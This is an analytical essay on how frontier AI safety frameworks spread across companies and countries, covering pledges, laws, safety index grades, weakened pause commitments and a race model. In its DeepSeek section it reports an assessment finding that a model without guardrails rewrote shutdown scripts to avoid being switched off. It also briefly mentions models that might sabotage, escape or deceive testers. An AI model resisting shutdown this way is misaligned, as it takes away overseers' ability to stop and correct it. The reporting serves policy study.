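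Pressure fits the next nine policies much better. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere, G42 and xAI all published theirs in February 2025, the month of the deadline. No company was added to the list in the following nine months, and in December 2025 every company on it had signed the Seoul pledge. If companies had mainly been imitating Anthropic, at least one that hadn't signed would probably have published a framework too, and more companies would probably have kept publishing them after the summit.

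The pressure was mild, since the pledge was voluntary and carried no penalty. Eight of the 20 signatories missed the deadline or published something narrower than they had pledged, apparently without consequences. The governments mostly supplied a deadline and an audience, and they let 16 companies commit at the same time. In Granovetter's terms, a company with a threshold of five, meaning it would commit only once five others had, saw fifteen others commit at once.

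The companies that signed the pledge may have been going to write a framework anyway, in which case the pledge would deserve little credit. This could explain why signatories published frameworks and others didn't, but not why so many signatories published in the same month.

Imitation better explains what the companies wrote. Nobody knows how to measure the chance that a model will help cause a catastrophe, so a legal team with a February deadline would sensibly start with the three policies that already existed. DiMaggio and Powell observed that early adopters of a practice tend to want its practical benefits, while many later ones want respectability. The thinner frameworks, which include oversight and update procedures but no thresholds, look like they were adopted for respectability.

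The professional route is the hardest to put dates on, but METR's part in it is visible. METR proposed the concept of these policies, catalogued the ones companies wrote, and offers to advise any developer that is thinking of writing one. It has also released a model framework into the public domain, with placeholders for a company to fill in (METR, 2025). The template draws mainly on the European code of practice and secondly on METR's own comparison of the companies' policies. The code is itself based on those policies. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk at the nonprofit FAR.AI, the speaker said that the code's "safety and security frameworks" are the companies' existing policies under another name. So a company that fills in METR's template today is copying a regulator's version of what Anthropic and its first followers wrote.

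Governments largely determined when most companies published their safety policies, while the leading labs and a few specialists shaped what the documents look like. This suggests that the next group of companies will not start publishing just because others have, and that someone will have to set them a deadline.

### The Chinese pledges and what followed

Zhipu was the only Chinese frontier developer among the original signatories in Seoul (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed a pledge that the Carnegie Endowment noted was similar to the Seoul commitments. The organiser was an industry alliance linked to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry.

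The two pledges are more alike in subject than in how much they require. The Chinese companies promised to define "realistic" baselines for risk, test their models' safety and reliability, simulate attacks on their own systems, and assess how people might abuse AI in frontier fields. They also promised to pay special attention to performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. None of the Chinese clauses that the Future of Life Institute quotes goes as far as the Seoul pledge, whose signatories promised to publish a framework and, if necessary, not to build a model.

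The companies renewed the pledge at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, this time under the China AI Safety and Development Association. The association had launched that February as China's counterpart to other governments' AI safety institutes. The new version put slightly more emphasis on frontier risks. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported that DeepSeek was conspicuously missing from the second round, and that no Chinese signatory of the Seoul pledge had fulfilled it.

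Outside bodies did more than the companies at first. In July 2025, CAICT tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu and rated nine of them medium-risk (ChinAI, *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*), but it anonymised most of its results. The same month, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a framework for frontier risks. The laboratory has since applied it to current models, most recently in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The laboratory had never signed anything in Seoul, so this is a rare case of the practice spreading without a pledge.

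Companies still rarely published safety results. SemiAnalysis, a research firm in California, looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them (3.6%), and for only nine at or before launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The count is somewhat harsh because it begins three years before the pledge and companies may have run tests without publishing them. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with the promise by 17 companies to make safety evaluation a priority.

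Some Chinese companies appeared to be taking up safety measures in the autumn of 2026. The headlines of Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, include a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance, and limits on offensive hacking in Moonshot's Kimi models. In September TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), whose preface warns that AI is beginning to improve itself and may develop faster than people can foresee and control. Earlier versions of the framework were voluntary guidance. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), observers at that summer's Shanghai conference found that Chinese developers generally treat safety as a matter of compliance. If they are right, official documents influence these developers more than a rival's example does.

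DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 is the clearest case of a framework crossing from one country to another. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each of these areas, DeepSeek compares a new model with two others: the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed ones. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) describes the three resulting tiers:

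- L1: the model is weaker than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek may publish its weights after the ordinary safety assessment.
- L2: it matches or beats the strongest open-weight model but not the leading closed ones. DeepSeek must also analyse it against a set of red lines, reduce the risks and get its ethics committee's approval.
- L3: it matches or beats the leading closed models. DeepSeek may publish the weights only with written evidence of a safety margin below the red lines.

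Before publishing any weights, DeepSeek will also test the model without the filters it uses on its own website, since people who download the model don't get them. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) confirms that the online service and the downloadable version are assessed separately. Few Western companies had much reason to address missing filters in their frameworks, because most of the leading labs' best models are closed. DeepSeek copied the practice but also adapted it to its own business.

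All three of DiMaggio and Powell's routes seem to lead to this document. The red lines come from the framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), which is imitation. The professional contact is easy to see too. A week earlier Concordia had published Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which DeepSeek had commissioned and had no power to change. One finding was that the model, without guardrails, rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of the relevant tests to avoid being switched off. (It often seemed to know that it was being tested, so the figure needs some caution.)

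Government pressure can also spread safety policies. In April 2026 ten Chinese government bodies issued rules requiring companies, universities and research institutes to set up AI ethics committees, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. DeepSeek's new committee, which has at least seven members, must approve L2 and L3 releases. DeepSeek's four risk areas are the same four that the European code makes compulsory, and it uses the European term "systemic risk". Someone at DeepSeek had probably read the code, but the company has taken no public position on it, so it would be rash to say that European law caused the policy.

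A careless competitor can loosen DeepSeek's rules even if DeepSeek doesn't change them, because the bar for the easy tier, L1, is the strongest open-weight model that anyone has published. Suppose Larkspur releases an untested open-weight model that is unusually good at finding ways into computer systems. DeepSeek's next model would then be L1 for cyberattacks instead of L2, and the ethics committee would no longer have to approve it. There is a case for this, since withholding an ability that anyone can already download protects very little.

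### Laws that require a framework

A law, like the bank's demand on Larkspur, can spread a safety practice even among companies that don't accept the reasons for it. Three laws now require something like a safety framework.

| Law | Whom the main safety duties cover | What they must do | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Test models, assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents | Duties since August 2025; the Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026 |
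| California's SB 53 | Developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before | Publish a framework and follow it, report on new models and serious incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same group, after amendments that brought it close to California's law | Much the same, with 72 hours to report an incident | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

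The thresholds are numbers of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which can be converted roughly into dollars. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in training, so 10²⁵ operations take about 7 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs about $14 million. California's threshold of 10²⁶ is ten times higher, or about $140 million for one training run.

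The EU also places lighter duties on providers of all general-purpose models, which it generally takes to be those trained with more than 10²³ operations, according to the Georgetown research centre CSET. These providers have to document their models and respect copyright law. Only providers of systemic-risk models have to address catastrophic risks, and the Act itself is vague about how.

The code of practice fills that gap. It isn't binding, but a company that signs can use it to show that it complies with the Act, while one that refuses has to show this some other way. The first commitment in the safety chapter is to adopt a framework. Companies that sign have to cover the risks of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and they also have to look for other risks. Barely half of the voluntary policies covered loss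 of control, but now every company that signs has to.

California's law, by contrast, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that covers a list of subjects, including the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, but it lets each company set its own thresholds. A company can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its published promises, which gives it a reason to promise less. The fine is small for a company of that size, so the main effect may be that lawyers question whether each sentence of the next draft is needed. In Europe, fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

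Lawmakers copy each other as well. New York's act and Illinois's SB 315 use California's definition of catastrophic risk, including its thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. By March 2026, Anthropic had added a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its original policy, and it uses the same figures, defining systemic risks by more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Anthropic explains that its original policy uses "catastrophic risk" for more extreme events, such as threats to humanity's existence. Those are the events its founders were worried about, but other companies may well decide that they need only a framework for the risks defined in law.

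### Which developers the laws cover

Companies rarely publish how much computing they used, so some of the entries for these six developers are judgements from revenue and public estimates.

| Developer | EU systemic-risk duties | EU code of practice | California's duty to publish a framework, and New York's from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Signed | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Declined to sign | Very likely |
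| xAI | Yes | Signed the safety chapter only | Yes |
| Mistral | Likely | Signed | Probably not |
| Alibaba | Depends on training compute | No public position | Depends on training compute |
| DeepSeek | Depends on training compute | No public position | Probably not |

Meta's case shows an advantage of law over pledges, which companies can decline. Meta rejected the European code but must still comply with the EU's AI Act, and California law requires it to have a framework. Meta added its loss-of-control chapter in April 2026, three months after California's SB 53 took effect. That law's list of catastrophic risks includes a model escaping its developer's control, so the law explains the new chapter at least as well as a change in Meta's views would.

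Mistral signed both the Seoul pledge and the European code, but it is still the only Western company the Future of Life Institute assesses that has no public safety framework. California's law would require it to publish one only if it trained a much larger model and its revenue passed the law's limit.

Whether these laws cover the Chinese developers depends on how much compute they use to train their models. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six times the number of parameters a model uses for each piece of text, multiplied by the number of pieces it was trained on. DeepSeek's V3, which made the company famous around the turn of 2025, used 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion pieces. Its training therefore took 6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³), or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold of 10²⁵. Meta's Llama 3.1, released half a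 year earlier, used 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion pieces, or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The EU would presume that Llama 3.1 poses a systemic risk but would not presume the same of V3, although V3 was at least as capable. The European Commission could still apply the rules to V3's successors, because it can designate a smaller model if it judges the risk to be comparable, but designation is not automatic. If DeepSeek did have a duty under a Californian or New York law, the state would have to enforce it against a company in Hangzhou.

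### Everyone else

Most people who build and publish AI models fall outside these policies, pledges and laws. No university signed the Seoul pledge, and a university group can't usually spend $14 million on one training run. The EU also exempts models developed purely for scientific research, and the bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 excluded accredited universities doing academic research. Small open-weight developers have fewer obligations even when the EU's general duties cover them. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) exempted free and open-source models without systemic risk from its transparency chapter, and applied its safety chapter only to models with systemic risk.

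People who modify an existing model have even fewer obligations. Under the Commission's guidelines, they generally take on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. DeepSeek may have to test its model without guardrails before publishing it, but someone who then removes the remaining safeguards and uploads the model again doesn't have to write a safety framework.

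Lawmakers left these groups out deliberately, and they were surely right to do so for Ines, the hypothetical translation researcher. Her models are small, and a policy on biological weapons would take her a week of paperwork and bring no benefit. China is an exception, since its ethics committee rules include universities. But ethics review covers much more than catastrophic risk, and a committee can approve a project like hers without discussing that risk.

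Larkspur is the harder case because a fixed threshold relies on danger and computing going together, and researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. If the computing needed for a given ability fell by two thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today, enough to fall under California's law if the developer is rich, would take about 10²⁵ in two years and less than 4 × 10²⁴ in three. Larkspur could then train it for about $5 million, publish the weights and be below the European threshold as well. It would need only to describe its copyright policy and its training data, whereas Anthropic, releasing a model with the same ability three years earlier, would have had to write a framework before release, test the model and report on it.

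## What companies do in practice, and how competition weakens it

To find out what a company does beyond publishing a safety framework, outsiders have to piece together its technical reports, news stories, lawsuits and answers to questionnaires. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2015 Puerto Rico meeting, does this about twice a year in its AI Safety Index. The three leading labs get mediocre grades but score well above the other developers, and the average gap has grown since the first edition. The leading labs have loosened their pause commitments, the most demanding part of their frameworks, and two of them openly mention competitors in the new versions.

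### The grades

For the Summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts then gave the companies letter grades in each domain, using fixed standards rather than a curve. Not every expert graded every domain, and each decided how to weight the indicators. The institute converted the letters to numbers (an A is 4 and an F is 0), averaged them within each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores to get each company's overall score.

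| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B− | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | D+ | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | D | B− |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D− | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | F | C− | F | D |
| Alibaba | D− (0.87) | F | C− | F | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D− | F | F | D |
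| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D− | F | D− |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | D− |

The two domains left out of the table are safety frameworks and governance, and the leading labs are ahead in both.

Existential safety covers plans for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, so it is the domain closest to what worried the leading labs' founders. It is also every company's weakest domain. The institute's summary gives C− as the highest grade, but no company in its table scored above D+. The reviewers found that none of the three labs had an explicit strategy for keeping such a system under control. The labs scored above an F because they publish relevant research and support outside researchers.

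The labs' testing has gaps too. The most direct way to measure how much an AI model helps with a dangerous task is a human uplift trial, in which some people attempt the task, or a harmless stand-in for it, with the model and others attempt it without. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute credited Anthropic with the only such trials on biological risk. A year later, no company had run one on the flagship model under review. Almost no company lets a truly independent party review its safety tests, and some outside testers are paid by the developer. Only OpenAI disclosed the timing of outside testing relative to use by its own staff, and it said the testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. Such use is already dangerous if the model is capable of sabotage or escape.

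### Whether the gap is closing

Six companies have appeared in all four editions of the Future of Life Institute's index, which began with *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024). Averaging their scores gives a rough measure of whether the other developers are catching up.

| Edition | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Meta, xAI and Z.ai | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 1.67 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
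| July 2025 | 2.17 | 0.97 | 1.20 |
| December 2025 | 2.35 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| July 2026 | 2.32 | 0.95 | 1.37 |

The gap first grew because the leading labs improved faster. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), the institute's announcement of the third edition, described a growing divide. Since then, the leading labs' average has slipped slightly, and the gap has grown only because xAI and Z.ai fell.

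Small changes in these scores mean little. If four reviewers grade a domain and one of them switches from a C to an F, the domain score falls by half a point and the company's overall score by 0.08. That is more than any of the leading labs lost between the last two editions. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed. It has also added indicators and replaced some reviewers. But the gap widened by more than half a point in a year and a half, probably too much for those changes alone to explain.

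One company, Meta, is improving, though the average doesn't show it. Its score has doubled, from 0.65 to 1.32, and has risen in every edition. Some practices have also spread. In July 2025 only OpenAI had published its whistleblowing policy. By the summer of 2026 Anthropic had too, and Google DeepMind and Meta had shared some details of theirs. DeepSeek published its framework after the latest grades, so its F for having none is out of date.

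### Meta and xAI

Between the last two editions, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. This is the opposite of what one would expect from their leaders' beliefs about safety. Elon Musk, xAI's founder, helped start OpenAI as a safer alternative to Google and later supported SB 1047, an earlier California safety bill, while Meta's chief AI scientist declined to sign the 2023 statement on extinction.

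Under its April 2026 framework, Meta compares each new model with a "reference class" of similar ones to predict what it will be able to do. It repeats its tests as training finishes, giving the model tools and other help so that the results reflect the most it can do. It also promises a report with every major release, including the test results and its reasons for releasing the model. Its bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who find flaws) cover catastrophic risks. Meta also answered the institute's survey, which it had skipped for the previous edition.

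The reviewers still found many problems at Meta. The company doesn't disclose which test results would count as too dangerous for chemical and biological risks. Its chief AI officer decides on releases, no auditor checks the process, and the framework gives the board no stated power to stop a release. Meta's written whistleblowing policy is reasonable, but the company has enforced an agreement that forbids someone from criticising it.

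xAI's framework, from August 2025, is more precise than most in one respect. It defines a catastrophic misuse event as one with more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and it sets numerical limits for two kinds of risk. But nothing in it connects crossing a limit to a decision about the model. Nobody in particular is responsible for that decision, and xAI reserves the right to conclude that a model's benefits outweigh the risk a test has revealed. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team and "gaping holes" in the testing. They gave xAI an F for current harms, citing reports that people had used its Grok chatbot to produce sexual images of children and to undress people in photographs. xAI also stopped answering the survey.

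California's law probably applies to both Meta and xAI, so it can't explain why they moved in different directions. The reviewers noticed a change in Meta's attitude after it reshuffled its leadership. Having more people to assign to the work may also have mattered, but the index contains no evidence about that. Whatever Musk believes about the danger, it has not led to much safety practice at xAI. Larkspur's chief executive illustrated the same gap between agreement and practice, at a company with far less money.

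### Objections to the index

Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises open models. It argued that its customers can build in whatever safety controls they need, and that letting a few companies decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone is itself a risk (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*). The complaint is partly fair, because one indicator is whether a company prevents users from training away a model's safeguards, and nobody knows how to do that reliably once the weights are public. But Mistral could still test its open models for dangerous abilities and publish the results, and write the framework it promised to publish when it signed the Seoul pledge.

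More generally, the index measures disclosure as well as safety. Ten of the 37 indicators are about sharing information, and much of the evidence in the other domains is whatever companies choose to publish. The institute admits that it can't verify what companies report and often can't tell whether a company does little about safety or just publishes little. The grades suggest that part of the gap between the leading labs and the rest comes from differences in disclosure. In risk assessment, where the evidence is mainly companies' own accounts of their tests, Z.ai and Alibaba got an F and the leading labs a C+. In current harms, where outside benchmarks count for much more, the two Chinese companies got a C−, not far below OpenAI and Google DeepMind and well above Meta.

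Many of the standards also started as habits of the leading labs. Anthropic invented the safety framework, and OpenAI was early to publish a detailed description of how its models should behave, so they do well when reviewers look for such things. The Future of Life Institute acknowledged in 2025 that self-governance and information-sharing are far less prominent in Chinese corporate culture, where companies rely more on government rules. The later editions give reviewers a summary of those rules. This bias would be a serious problem for judging which company is the most responsible, but it is less of a problem for tracking whether the leading labs' practices have spread, because those are the practices one would want to count.

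The institute also campaigns on AI policy. In February 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in the United States, and its listed projects include the October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until it is controllable and has public support. Endorsing that statement is one of the index's indicators, so a company can gain credit by supporting the publisher's own cause. It can't be much credit, since Z.ai's chief executive signed and Z.ai still got an F for existential safety. Axios pointed out that several of the reviewers, such as Stuart Russell and David Krueger, prominently warn about advanced AI. Such reviewers might well grade every company harshly, but it is harder to see why they would favour the leading labs, which they criticise as much as any others.

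The Foundation Model Transparency Index, published by a different team, from Stanford and other universities, provides a partial check. It scores developers out of 100 for what they disclose about their training data, computing power, models and users. Its specific yes-or-no indicators leave less room for a reviewer's general opinion of a company. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI again scored higher than the other developers that appear in both indexes, though by much smaller margins, and xAI tied for last place with a score of 14.

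The transparency index measures only disclosure, so it can't show whether the leading labs are safer. A company can be transparent without showing the same concern about catastrophe. IBM had the highest score, 95, although it never published a full framework for severe risks. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and Meta's fell from 60 to 31 while its safety grade was slowly rising. Some of the fall must come from new indicators and newly added companies, but little in these results suggests that openness is spreading.

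### How the pause commitments weakened

So far, the leading labs have set the practices that other companies copy or fail to copy. But competitors' actions also affect how careful the leading labs are prepared to be. This effect is most visible in the pause commitments, which the Future of Life Institute traced through successive versions of four companies' frameworks.

| Company | Earlier promise | Later version |
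|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 2024: put development or release on hold if a model became dangerous before protections were ready | 2025: first "may" put it on hold, then no such promise |
| OpenAI | 2023: release only models whose risk, after protections, is "medium" or lower | April 2025: may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Anthropic | 2023: pause training or delay release whenever its safety measures fall behind | February 2026: delay as needed, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
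| Meta | 2025: "Stop" at the critical level of risk, "Do not release" at the high level | April 2026: "Develop with mitigations" and "Deploy with mitigations" |

Anthropic's change attracted the most attention because its promise had been the plainest. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, the 2023 policy called the protections required at each level of ability "AI Safety Levels", and Anthropic committed to pause if it couldn't have them ready in time. ("RSP" stands for Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's name for its framework.)

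Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February, saying it had learned a great deal about the policy's benefits and shortcomings. The new version separates what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do from the less ambitious measures that Anthropic will take regardless of what other companies do. The old version had combined the two. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors".

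Anthropic reasoned that the level of catastrophic risk depends on several developers, so taking strong precautions regardless of what the others do might be counterproductive. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, the company blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

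In exchange, Anthropic promised more openness. Every three to six months it will publish a risk report on its models, covering the dangers, the evidence, the protections and the reasons for going ahead. An outside reviewer must examine the report if it covers highly capable models and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. About once a year, another outside party will check whether the company followed its procedures. If the main argument for going ahead is that rivals pose as much risk anyway, the chief executive needs the agreement of both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to represent the company's public mission, to approve the report.

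One of the institute's reviewers thought that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The dates only partly support this. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already weakened their promises in 2025, before Anthropic did. Meta's change came six weeks after Anthropic's, which may suggest influence, but a company of Meta's size had probably started rewriting its framework before then. The four companies also did not all give the same reason. OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies refer to competitors, but the institute quotes no such clause from Google DeepMind's or Meta's.

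### The argument about the change

Critics say that a pause commitment with an exception for competition fails under the pressure it was meant to withstand. If three companies would each pause only if the others did, all three could carry on, and each could correctly say that its rivals hadn't stopped. The institute's reviewers called this a collective race to the bottom. Russell, who was on the panel, went further and said that companies now plan to release systems even when that is demonstrably unsafe. This seems too strong, because the policies permit such a release in some circumstances, which is different from planning one. But the old versions of the policies were supposed to rule it out.

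Judging a model by how much risk it adds to what rivals are already creating can also hide the total risk. Suppose five companies each release a model with an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. Each can truthfully say that most of the danger comes from the other four. Together they have created a risk of almost 10% (1 − 0.98⁵ = 0.096), yet no company would describe that risk as unacceptable in its own report.

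*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change written from inside Anthropic, replies that the commitment was never as firm as people assumed. The company could always revise the policy, and earlier versions specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. The author accepts that it was easy to get a different impression. This fairly answers the charge of breaking a promise, but it also implies that the promise was always worth less than many people thought when they praised it.

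Anthropic argues that if the most careful company stops for six months and nobody else does, the most capable model at the end of that time may belong to someone less careful, and the pause may have achieved nothing. The strength of this argument depends on how large the danger is and what the company would do with the time. If its model could help a novice build a biological weapon, holding it back for six months would prevent harm during those months, even if a rival then released something similar.

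Rohin Shah, who joined Google DeepMind after making the forecast about researchers' concern, has argued that fixed commitments go out of date. In 2023 nobody knew which tests would be informative, which protections would work or how models would be used in 2026. A company bound by a threshold from that time might have to stop work on a harmless model because of its result on an old test, or might feel free to release a dangerous one because the test never covered the danger. The second outcome could be disastrous. Shah works for a company that dropped its own promise to pause, but his point is still a good one.

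Outdated thresholds are a better reason to update commitments than to remove them. If age were the only problem, companies would probably have tightened some thresholds and loosened others. Their lists of risks did change in roughly this way, with Google DeepMind adding manipulation and misalignment and Meta adding loss of control. But all four companies weakened their promises to stop, which competition explains much better than outdated thresholds do.

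### A model of the race

In "Racing to the Precipice" (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled how competition could push even worried developers to take risks. In their model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and the winner decides what happens to everyone. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest value of capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, all the teams suffer a disaster.

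A team values winning safely at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by 0.2. If the leader picks safety level *s*, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a level just below *s* − 0.2, which gives it a chance of about *s* − 0.2 of winning safely. Staying behind is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to the second team, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. It will overtake if *s* − 0.2 is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, that is, if *s* is greater than 0.2/*e*. The highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is therefore its lead divided by the enmity (or 1, if that is more than 1).

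With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can reach a safety level of 0.4 and still win, so there is a 60% chance of disaster. If its lead shrinks to 0.1, the chance of disaster rises to 80%. If the lead stays at 0.2 but enmity falls to 0.25, the chance falls to 20%. Nobody in this example wants a disaster or is mistaken about the danger. The leader would like to be more careful, but then it would lose to a team that is even less careful.

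More teams tend to raise the risk of disaster because they shrink the leader's lead. If each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1, the best team leads the second best by an average of 1/3 with two teams, 1/6 with five and 1/11 with ten. With enmity of 0.5, the average chance of disaster is as follows:

| Teams | Average lead | Average chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 42% |
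| 5 | 0.17 | 67% |
| 10 | 0.09 | 82% |

These percentages depend entirely on the numbers chosen and are not forecasts. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found, to their surprise, that the danger can increase when teams know more about each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is slightly behind can tell exactly how much safety to give up to get ahead. If this holds outside the model, public rankings of the most capable AI systems make the race more dangerous.

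Anthropic's new policy fits the model closely. The company promises to delay only while it has a significant lead, and in the model a significant lead is what allows a company to be careful. But the model leaves out most of what might help. Real companies can sign agreements, governments can set a minimum level of safety, and customers such as Larkspur's bank may refuse to buy from a careless developer. Some precautions barely slow a company down, and some make the product better. Being first may also matter much less than the model assumes. The model shows why concern alone might not be enough, but it doesn't measure how much risk companies are actually taking.

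### Whether worry created the competitors

If more teams mean more danger, the people who worried first may be partly to blame. Four of the nine companies in the index (the three leading labs and xAI) have founders who were publicly worried about catastrophic risk. Musk started xAI after falling out with OpenAI. In the model's terms, starting a company because you don't trust the existing ones adds a team and is also a sign of high enmity.

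The usual defence is that someone would have built powerful AI anyway. Google had its own large AI research group besides DeepMind, Meta and several Chinese companies were investing heavily, and the ideas behind language models were public. On this view, the choice was whether the race would include some companies worried about safety. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model can't show whether this is right, because it gives all teams the same preferences and so can't represent a team that cares more about safety than the others.

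The defence is convincing that powerful AI would have been built without OpenAI and Anthropic, but less convincing that it would have been built as soon. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT led Google and many others to speed up, and Anthropic became a close rival to OpenAI within a few years. By the summer of 2026, the Future of Life Institute was describing Anthropic as arguably the leading driver of the race to superintelligence. A few years' delay would have been valuable, since safety research was then a tiny field. But the same companies invented safety frameworks, published some of the main research on alignment and get the best safety grades. It is not obvious that Google or Meta would have written a framework if they had been alone at the frontier.

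Worry about AI probably added competitors and sped up AI development. Whether the world is less safe as a result depends on what other companies would have done in their place, and there is no good evidence about that. The charge that worry about AI increased competition is especially awkward for Anthropic, which gave up its pause commitment because of competitors and is itself one of the competitors that OpenAI can point to.

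### Calls to slow everyone down

A company that feels unable to slow down alone can ask for a rule that slows everyone. Within days of each other in June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having an option to slow or pause frontier development. Google DeepMind's chief executive had also said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute noted that many conditions were attached. Several well-funded companies in several countries, including China, would have to stop at the same time and on terms everyone could verify. No company offered to go first, and none of the proposals defined what would trigger a pause or end it.

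The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July asked for something more practical, a reliable way to pace AI development, which would make it possible to meet some of those conditions. They addressed the US government rather than their own employers, as one would expect of people who believe that no company can slow down alone.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed him. In November he proposed legislation in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2". Companies at the frontier would have to assess their models' risks, let outsiders test them and accept evaluators inside the company. The government could block a training run that was too risky. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

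A compulsory wait would keep the companies it covered from losing ground to each other, which is the main problem with a voluntary one. If every American lab had to wait 90 days, they could still lose ground to developers abroad. A lab eight months ahead of its nearest foreign rival would lose more than a third of its lead with one wait, and all of it after three, unless the rival had to wait too. Ninety days is also a short time to understand a system that may be able to deceive its testers, although it is much longer than a company has when a rival is about to launch.

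Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from new ones. The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic can afford evaluators and legal teams more easily than a company like Larkspur. But the heaviest duties would fall on frontier companies, including Anthropic, and a mandatory wait would hurt the leader at least as much as any other company.

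Other critics thought that Anthropic was doing too little. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 statement on extinction that Amodei signed, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the weakened pause commitment. By their count, more than 1,000 people signed within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. According to The Next Web, the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster. They probably agree on little beyond the statement itself, so the number of signatures shows how widespread distrust of Anthropic is, but not the reasons for it.

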